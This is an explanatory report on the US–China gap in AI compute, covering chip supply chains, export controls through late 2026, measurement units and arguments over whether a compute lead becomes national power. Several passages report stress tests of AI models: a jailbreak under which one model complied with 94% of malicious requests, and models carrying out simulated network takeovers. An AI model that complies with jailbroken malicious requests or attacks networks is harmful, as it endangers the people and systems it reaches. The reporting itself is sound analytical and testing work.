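# The AI compute gap between the United States and China: why it is treated as a security matter, how it is measured, and where it may stand in 2028

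## What AI compute is and how it became subject to export controls

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies, governments and researchers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for this work and installed by the thousand in data centers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) sold by the American company Nvidia. Google has its own chips, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei has the Ascend series. The United States has far more AI compute than China, and since October 2022 it has restricted what Chinese companies may buy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%, or about 13 times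 as much. Epoch AI, a research institute, bases such estimates on company accounts, analysts' figures and its own study of data centers, and other ways of counting give different ratios.

### Chips, clusters and the companies that make them

The two main parts of an AI chip are the logic die and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic die is the silicon that does the arithmetic, chiefly multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. The HBM sits beside it in stacks, which hold those numbers and feed them to the die. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins die and memory into one product. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Nvidia's H100 and later H200, both of the Hopper generation, have the same die, but the H100 has five memory stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. The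 H200 calculates no faster, but it runs trained models better because its die spends less time waiting for data.

During training, chips process huge amounts of text or other data and adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Inference runs the finished model for users or tasks. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again and do a little arithmetic with them. Serving many users at once reduces this repeated fetching but does not eliminate it. In training, the chip processes many examples together and uses each fetched number many times. This is why memory speed usually limits inference and arithmetic speed usually limits training, as IFP notes. A rule that caps only arithmetic speed therefore restricts training more than inference.

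The same chips can do both training and inference, and inference now uses a large share of all compute. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites an expectation that inference will account for up to two-thirds of the total in 2026, as companies deploy AI agents and let models use more computation on each question.

No single chip can train a leading model, so operators join thousands of them in a cluster. A few chips share a server, and a fast network links the servers so that the chips can split one job and keep exchanging partial results. In June 2025 Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. The GB200s belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Because clusters pool their chips, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. IFP estimates that Chinese companies with access to H200s could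 match American training clusters built from Blackwells for about 50% more money. However, IFP also reports that Huawei's software is prone to faults that are hard to fix and cause more trouble in larger clusters.

Few companies can make AI chips or the components and machinery they require. Nvidia and Google design chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity and packages almost all the leading American AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend chips, SMIC fabricates their dies, and CXMT makes DRAM, the ordinary memory from which manufacturers build HBM stacks. A finished chip needs a die, memory and packaging,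 so the scarcest of the three limits output. IFP points out that spare wafers yield no extra chips when packaging has run out. A government that wants to slow a rival can therefore intervene at several points in the supply chain, and the US government has done so at most of them.

### Stock and flow; owner, location and user

In public debate, people confuse several quantities that can differ by a factor of two or more. Two of these are the stock, which is the compute in place on a given date, and the flow, which is the compute buyers add over a period. Epoch AI's 5% is a share of the stock.

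New AI chips are being added fast enough to change a country's share of the total stock substantially within a year or two. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If yearly additions keep growing at that rate and no chips retire, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the stock's computing power (1 divided by 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ..., which sums to 1.67). A country that owns 10% of the stock and obtains only 2% of next year's chips would then see its share fall to 5.2% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%), even though it has more chips than before. The ratio between two countries' additions in a given year can therefore be much larger than the ratio between their stocks. IFP, for instance, projected that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much 2026-produced compute as China if China got no American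 chips, legally or by smuggling. Because that is a conditional forecast of one year's additions, the difference between it and Epoch AI's stock ratio does not show that the gap has widened.

A chip may be owned in one country, located in a second and used from a third. If an Australian firm buys Nvidia chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese AI company, the Chinese company can train its model on them, but counts of chips owned by Chinese companies and of chips located in China would both omit them. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all their compute from cloud providers, so a table of chip owners shows little of the compute available to either company.

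China's share depends heavily on which of these a study counts:

- *Owned.* Just over 5% at the end of 2025, in Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.
- *Located.* About 10% of the compute deployed since 2022, against 72% for the United States. This comes from customs records and estimates of China's own production, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises.
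- *Used.* About 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), meaning as much peak arithmetic speed as that many H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, and gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Against a world total of some 20 million, the central figure is 14%.

These three figures cover different periods and rest on different data, and the last ranges from 9% to 24%. The difference between any two of them therefore does not measure smuggling or rental.

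A country's total compute can also be much larger than what it has at any one site. Chinese companies together held about a million H100e (5% of 20 million), enough to fill more than three clusters the size of Colossus in June 2025. But Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranked as the world's largest in November 2026. The national total affects how many companies a country can supply and how many users it can serve. For the biggest single training run, the size of the largest cluster, or of several linked ones, matters more.

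### US controls and China's response, 2022 to 2026

The controls began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A company that wants to export a listed item must apply to BIS for a license. On October 17, 2023, BIS added two rules, one on computing chips and the other, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), on manufacturing equipment. BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded with the H20, a Hopper chip with its performance reduced to stay below the rules' thresholds. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send advanced chips to a firm with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, even if the firm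 takes delivery outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

On December 2, 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list, tightened the equipment rules and claimed jurisdiction over more goods made outside the United States. Without that wider jurisdiction, the memory rule would have left a large gap, because two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the purpose as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended license requirements to much of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

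In 2025 the United States partly reversed its policy, and China began to refuse chips that the United States was willing to let it buy. The Trump administration tightened controls on the H20 and then said it would approve sales, but Chinese regulators banned its import. In November Trump declined to allow Blackwell chips to be sold to China, and in December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS formalized this in a rule released on January 13, 2026. It had previously presumed that it would deny licenses for such chips, but under the new rule it would judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips case by case (Mayer Brown, 2026).

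Exporters of H200 chips had to certify that the sale would not reduce supply to American customers, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States, and report on remote users in countries of concern. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says that exports also could not exceed half of what the supplier shipped for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance (TPP). In US rules, TPP combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the bit length of its numbers. A presidential proclamation of January 14 put a 25% tariff on the chips. The government could collect it because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

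Few of these chips reached China. A House committee later released records of licenses that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026, with entries labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that no Chinese firm had yet bought an H200, because Beijing wanted investment to go to its own industry. Domestic chips took nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, where Nvidia had held more than 90% before US restrictions tightened in 2023 (The Straits Times, *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*). By mid-July, more buyers had licenses, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

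Some chips did reach China in the autumn. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At $27,000 a chip, the price IFP gives for Chinese orders, that would be about 89,000 H200s, though Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from the H200. Around 600,000 more H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An estimate of China's compute based on American approvals would therefore have been off by several hundred thousand chips. On November 17, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, and gave no reason.

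In the same week, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access, in force since November 19, to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centers to rent the chips they cannot import. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies with headquarters in China, or in some twenty other countries including Russia and Iran, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that this equals roughly 750 H100s. That is a tiny fraction of a leading cluster. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, whatever their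 use, unless the recipient is an American company. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule has been formally rescinded.

Controls that once depended on a chip's destination and buyer thus now also depend on its user. It is uncertain whether the law allows this. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it had asked Congress for a statute to cover remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the agency has authority for every part of the rule.

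On November 17, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese firms and third countries. It threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Regulations Beijing adopted in April 2026 already allow it to retaliate against "discriminatory restrictions" by foreign governments.

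Congress may soon go further than the administration has. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and has its own provisions on remote access. The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would have Washington negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools from firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. None of the three was law as of December 4.

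## The argument that a compute lead becomes national power

The American export controls assume that the country with more compute will be the more powerful one. That conclusion depends on four causal claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. More training compute produces more capable models.
2. More inference compute lets a country run more AI workers at once.
3. More compute for experiments yields better algorithms, so a lead grows over time.
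4. Whoever gets a dangerous capability first has a military or intelligence advantage until the rival catches up.

These claims describe two routes to power. A country with more compute than its rival could run more AI workers and become richer, even if the rival's models were just as good. Getting a dangerous capability first could matter even if the leading country had few chips to spare, because one good model may be enough for an attack. Evidence for one route therefore does little to support the other.

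### More training compute, better models

The link between training compute and model quality has the best evidence. Developers have found that performance improves predictably with more training compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five and a half months. Janet Egan works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded her report. xAI used a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs and about 6.4 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025.

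As algorithms improve, a country with less compute can match today's best model later. By Egan's figures, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. This rate and her figure for compute growth give a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose that China's largest training run always has a tenth of the compute of America's largest, that compute for both doubles every 5.5 months, as Egan's figure implies, and that new algorithms reach both countries at once. Efficiency doubles every 8 months, so the product of compute and efficiency doubles every 3.3 months (1 ÷ (1/5.5 + 1/8)). A tenfold disadvantage equals 3.3 doublings, which would put China about 11 months behind.

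The actual capability lag, the time one country's best models take to reach the level the other's have already reached, seems to be shorter. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) rated the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Under the same assumptions, a six-month lag corresponds to a 3.6-fold difference in training compute.

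One explanation is that the two countries differ more in total compute than in the compute used for a single training run. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make as many units or try as many new designs. American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training their most advanced models, so a Chinese company that concentrated its chips could stay close. Smuggled chips, offshore compute and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) shorten the lag further. Heim expected the shortage to matter more as training runs grew, because matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with more electricity and harder engineering.

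Chinese executives say the chip shortage hurts. Egan reports that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang wants to buy those chips, so he has a reason to stress the point, but his claim fits the scaling evidence.

### More inference compute, more AI workers

Heim thinks American policymakers worry too much about who has the best single model. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but argued that the United States would keep its real advantage because it could run far more AI systems. He treats these systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues one has never met. The number an economy can employ depends on its compute, so the United States, with roughly ten times as much as China, could put proportionally more of them to work in drug discovery,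 logistics, robotics and AI research. A chart in the same commentary shows a smaller lead, with the United States holding 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further and describes AI chips as the currency of economic power. It argues that wealth and population used to limit a state's influence, and that AI makes population matter less because it turns capital into labor. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. His co-authors have commercial interests in the subject. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invests in AI and defense companies, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a supplier to AI developers and the US military, when the paper was published.

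An example shows what a tenfold difference could mean. Take one country with 10 million H100e and another with 1 million, and assume the following:

- Each country uses half its compute for inference.
- An AI worker uses 5 million tokens to do what a skilled person does in an hour. This comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute allowed Anthropic's model 100 million tokens for a simulated cyberattack that would take a person about 20 hours.
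- One H100e processes 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. This is a round number chosen for the example, and real rates vary widely with the model and the length of the text.
- Both countries' models work equally well.

Each AI worker then needs 1.4 H100e (5 ÷ 3.6), so the larger country can run 3.6 million at once and the smaller one 360,000. Since AI workers can run all 168 hours of the week and a person works about 40, they would do the work of about 15 million full-time employees in the larger country and 1.5 million in the smaller one.

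| Assumption | Workers in the larger country | Workers in the smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country uses half its compute for inference | 3.6 million | 360,000 | 10 |
| As above, but the smaller country's models need a third of the compute per task | 3.6 million | 1.1 million | 3.3 |
| Each country spends 500,000 H100e on training and research, and the rest on inference | 6.8 million | 360,000 | 19 |

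The number of workers is much less certain than the ratio. If a chip processed 100 tokens a second, both countries would have a tenth as many workers. Claude Mythos Preview also finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so counting only completed jobs would cut both figures by about 70%. The ratio changes only when the two countries differ in something besides the size of their chip stocks. The last row of the table shows why Heim stresses economies of scale. A country trains its best model only once, however many copies it runs, so the country with fewer chips spends a larger share of them on keeping up, leaving fewer for everything else.

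Because inference depends heavily on memory speed, a country whose chips have slow memory would run fewer AI workers than expected from its H100e total. The value of each additional worker is harder to estimate. A company with ten times as many AI chemists still has to wait for laboratory trials and regulators, and the first hundred thousand workers will probably get the most valuable jobs. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, says that the productivity gains that would justify American investment in AI had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. Heim's claim that extra compute grows into a broader economic advantage is therefore still a forecast.

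### Does a lead compound?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that a compute lead reinforces itself, which would make it much more valuable. A company with more compute can run more experiments, the experiments lead to better algorithms, and better algorithms get more out of every chip. This effect grows as models take over more of the research. In Anthropic's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead. Anthropic sells AI models, competes with the Chinese companies it writes about and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends.

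Egan describes the same cycle, and adds that AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Automated research could make this head start much more valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times, the equivalent of a million researchers. They think even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If research reaches that point, there would be plenty of ideas but testing them would require chips, so the country with more compute for experiments would have a larger advantage than it has now.

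Anthropic offers no measurement of the loop's strength. A lead compounds only if extra experiments keep producing useful discoveries. If ten times the compute yields only twice as many discoveries, the advantage in algorithms will be modest. The leader also has to keep each discovery to itself long enough to make the next one, and Egan acknowledges that rivals can copy algorithms quickly.

Evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that Chinese companies caught up faster than any such lead grew. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the leading closed ones. Through most of 2025, the open models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber skills. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind. A strongly compounding lead should have widened the gap. The comparison covers only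 cyber skills, though, and AISI warns that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that American models made in April 2026.

Anthropic attributes the short lag to distillation, smuggled chips and offshore compute, and expects it to lengthen if the US government closes those channels. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution disagrees in part. He told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese companies had published real innovations (Chan 2026). Z.ai, for example, adopted an attention method from DeepSeek that reduces arithmetic and memory use. If Chan is right, closing the channels would lengthen the lag by less than Anthropic expects, because part of China's progress comes from its own research.

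### First access: Claude Mythos Preview

The fourth claim is easiest to examine in hacking, where a government can use a new model without building a new weapon. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected partners. AISI instructed the model to attack simulated networks. It succeeded 73% of the time in expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation, which the first version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10.

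The ability to find software flaws can serve defense or attack, so it matters who has it first. With access to Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. An intelligence service with that model could have found many of the same Firefox bugs and kept them secret from the developers. The advantage could also last after the other country catches up, because an intruder already inside a network may stay there after the original flaw is fixed.

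It is uncertain how far such an attacker would have got. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's scenario of attacks on critical infrastructure goes beyond what these tests establish.

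China seems to have matched part of this capability within months. In June, security researchers said that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding software flaws, though it trailed American models in many other areas (NDTV's *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos*, relaying The Wall Street Journal). The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep also found that it performed as well as leading American models on their tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

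Chinese models took longer to match American ones at carrying out complete attacks. AISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus models from before Mythos. In October, the security firm Irregular tested its successor, GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). A test published in November found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ahead of models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at exploiting flaws planted in web applications, but it included no Anthropic model (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). These results suggest that the first country to have such a model would have been alone for about two months in finding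 flaws and for at least six months in carrying out long attacks. Models that either government keeps secret could change both estimates.

Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, makes much the same argument as Anthropic, with the roles reversed. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September he described Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote of a new phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI", and said that some countries' ability to find many flaws quickly endangered China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and he did not mention China's own hacking operations. A Chinese security analyst whom Anthropic quotes wrote that China was "still sharpening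 our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

The number of attacks has not yet borne out either government's fears. Martin reports that by mid-September discoveries of software flaws had reached record levels, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion. Successful espionage might not appear in such counts, so they are weak evidence that the advantage went unused.

### Why a smaller stock may be enough

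Once a model exists, many military uses of it need few chips. At the 1,000 tokens a second assumed above, one attempt at AISI's simulated attack would occupy a single H100e for about 28 hours. A country with a million H100e could run about 860 attempts a day on 0.1% of its stock. A drone can use only the processor it carries, and a military headquarters has far fewer users than a popular chatbot. If most military uses are like this, a tenfold compute gap restricts China's civilian economy much more than its armed forces.

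That objection has limits, because the armed forces still need someone to train the model, and training takes large clusters. Some uses can also absorb almost any amount of compute. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. An intelligence service searching all of its rival's software could use a very large number of chips.

Armed forces are also slow to absorb new technology, because they have to buy and test equipment, connect it to older systems and retrain people. If this takes the leading country three years and its rival two, the rival will have the better AI in service even if its models are six months behind. Anthropic expects much less delay, and says a government could field a new capability in targeting, swarm coordination or finding software flaws within weeks. That is believable for hacking tools, which run on computers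 an agency already has, but much less so for weapons, because a better targeting model still needs drones, radio links and trained crews. The superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss, such as a network that locates every submarine or a shield against nuclear missiles, would need years of manufacturing even if AI produced the designs overnight.

Anthropic also reports that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. These purchases are a reason for concern about Chinese military AI, but they also suggest that models somewhat behind the best American ones are already good enough for some military work.

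A broader objection is that a country gains from AI by using it widely, and that having the best model may matter less. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers aim more to put AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Chan says Chinese industry is "running several different AI races" in efficiency, adoption and robotics. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan grants that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most advanced models and China as betting on wide deployment, and finds China gaining in the areas where a lead is hardest to reverse.

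Anthropic accepts part of this. It considers model capability the most important front, but says China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more effectively and selling them cheaply around the world. Heim also thinks deployment matters more than a brief lead on benchmarks, but he reaches the opposite conclusion from Chan about who benefits, because he expects compute to limit how much AI a country can deploy. Heim and Chan therefore disagree about what limits adoption. If chips do, the United States is ahead in adoption too. If adoption depends instead on how many companies can reorganize their work around AI, or how many factories can build robots, many of the extra American chips will do work of little value.

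China's stock of chips does not limit the spread of its open-weight models either, because foreign users run them on their own hardware. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chen presents this openness as a national policy. In his September article he called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries close the "intelligence gap", and he criticized export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". He leaves out the influence that worries Egan, which China gains when other countries depend on its technology.

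Efficient algorithms could also make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and on storing numbers with fewer bits. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. If compute use differed as much as price, the smaller country in the example above would run more AI workers than the larger one. But prices also reflect profit margins and subsidies, and the comparison covers only tasks that were easy for both models.

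Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply what compute can do but cannot replace it. American companies can adopt any method that Chinese companies publish and run it on more chips. This argument is convincing where any improvement gives an advantage, as in a contest between attackers and defenders of the same network, but less so for work with a fixed standard. A model that already reads invoices correctly gains little from ten times the compute, and a country that needs only such models can manage with less.

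### Is a large lead more dangerous than near-parity?

Even if a compute lead does become power, it may not make the leader safer. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the weaker side would not wait for the stronger one to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental tasks. If the stronger side kept control of the system, it could dominate other states, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project early. They could begin with spying, then tamper with training runs and hack a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

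They think it would be very hard for a leader to protect itself. No defense can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting an above-ground data center, and building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long. They expect the threat alone to deter states from attempting a monopoly, provided each side can see what the other is doing and knows how it would respond. They therefore recommend inspections, agreed rules for escalation and data centers far from cities.

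Their historical examples give only partial support. The Stuxnet computer worm did sabotage Iran's nuclear program. But the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and did not do it, and nobody acted on Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. Bombing an American data center would also be an attack on a nuclear power, and the attacker would have to be sure the project was close enough to success to justify the risk. AI progress is gradual, and a training run for a dangerous system can look from the outside like one for a commercial product. That uncertainty could make a government hold back, or strike a harmless project by mistake.

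Anthropic worries more about a close race. If Chinese companies are level with American ones or just behind, it argues, companies on both sides will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It wants the United States to build a lead of 12 to 24 months, and believes safety talks with China would go better from that position. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

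These figures suggest that Chinese companies take fewer precautions, but they do not show that a close race is the cause. A large lead over China also would not end the pressure on American companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing each other. Anthropic's argument assumes that the leader would spend some of its extra time on safety, but a company that wants to beat its domestic rivals may use none of it that way.

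Hendrycks and colleagues make different recommendations from Anthropic, but they also think that a race encourages recklessness. They fear that officials might accept a risk above 10% of losing control of an AI system rather than fall behind. Anthropic expects a state that is one or two years behind to become more willing to negotiate, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state facing a large and growing disadvantage to threaten sabotage, and to carry it out if the threat failed.

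The present situation has elements of both. The United States has far more compute than China, but Chinese models follow American ones within months. American companies therefore already feel the pressure of a close race, and Beijing has reason to fear a much larger American lead later. China can see new American data centers in satellite images long before it can know what models they will train, so it may have to judge the threat by the amount of compute alone.

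## How different chips are put on one scale

A government comparing its compute with a rival's has to choose a unit, and the choice can change the result by a factor of several. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. For the same chips, the ratio is 26 to 1 in peak arithmetic speed and about 18 to 1 in memory speed. How much work the chips will do also depends on their software and the network between them.

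### Arithmetic speed and number formats

The usual measure of arithmetic speed is FLOP/s, the number of additions and multiplications a chip can do in a second. It depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, and FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4. Halving the number of bits makes each number less precise but usually lets a chip process about twice as many per second. The H100's peak is 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. A petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s.

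Developers want the shortest format that does not make a model's answers worse. Short formats work better for inference than for training, where rounding errors can build up over many steps. A chip's FP4 speed therefore matters mainly for inference.

Some manufacturers also quote a "sparse" speed, which assumes the chip can skip part of the arithmetic because many of the model's numbers are zero. On the H100, this doubles the quoted speed. Developers have to prepare a model to benefit from skipping, and according to Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), the method tends to make models less accurate and adds work during training. Qualcomm also makes chips and usually quotes dense speeds, which assume no skipping.

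US export rules need a single number for each chip, whatever format it uses. The first version, in 2022, multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length. Exporters objected that nobody had defined an "operation". AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which one company might count as one operation and another as two. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency accepted the objection and introduced total processing performance (TPP):

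TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because it counts each step as two operations, which settles the dispute. Published FLOP/s figures already count steps that way, so TPP is a chip's dense speed in teraFLOP/s times the bit length, using whichever format gives the highest result. For the H200, Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* multiplies 989.5 teraFLOP/s by 16 bits and gets 15,832. FP8 gives the same result because the speed doubles and the bit length halves. The H100 has the same die and therefore the same TPP.

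Total processing performance (TPP) does not account for memory, so the Bureau of Industry and Security set limits on both when it made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of a chip if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second.

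### Converting Huawei's 2026 output

Researchers who compare whole companies or countries usually count in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's in the same number format, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI normally uses dense FP8 speeds. Huawei's older Ascend 910C has no FP8 circuits, so for that chip Epoch AI compares FP16 speeds.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce three kinds of Ascend chip in 2026, and estimates the numbers mainly from the memory Huawei can get. Two of these, the 950PR and 950DT, have the same logic silicon but different memory.

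| Chip | Units | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) | H100 in the same format | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 1 (FP8) | 1.979 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 1 (FP8) | 1.979 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.78 (FP16) | 0.989 | 0.789 | 339,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | | | 880,000 |

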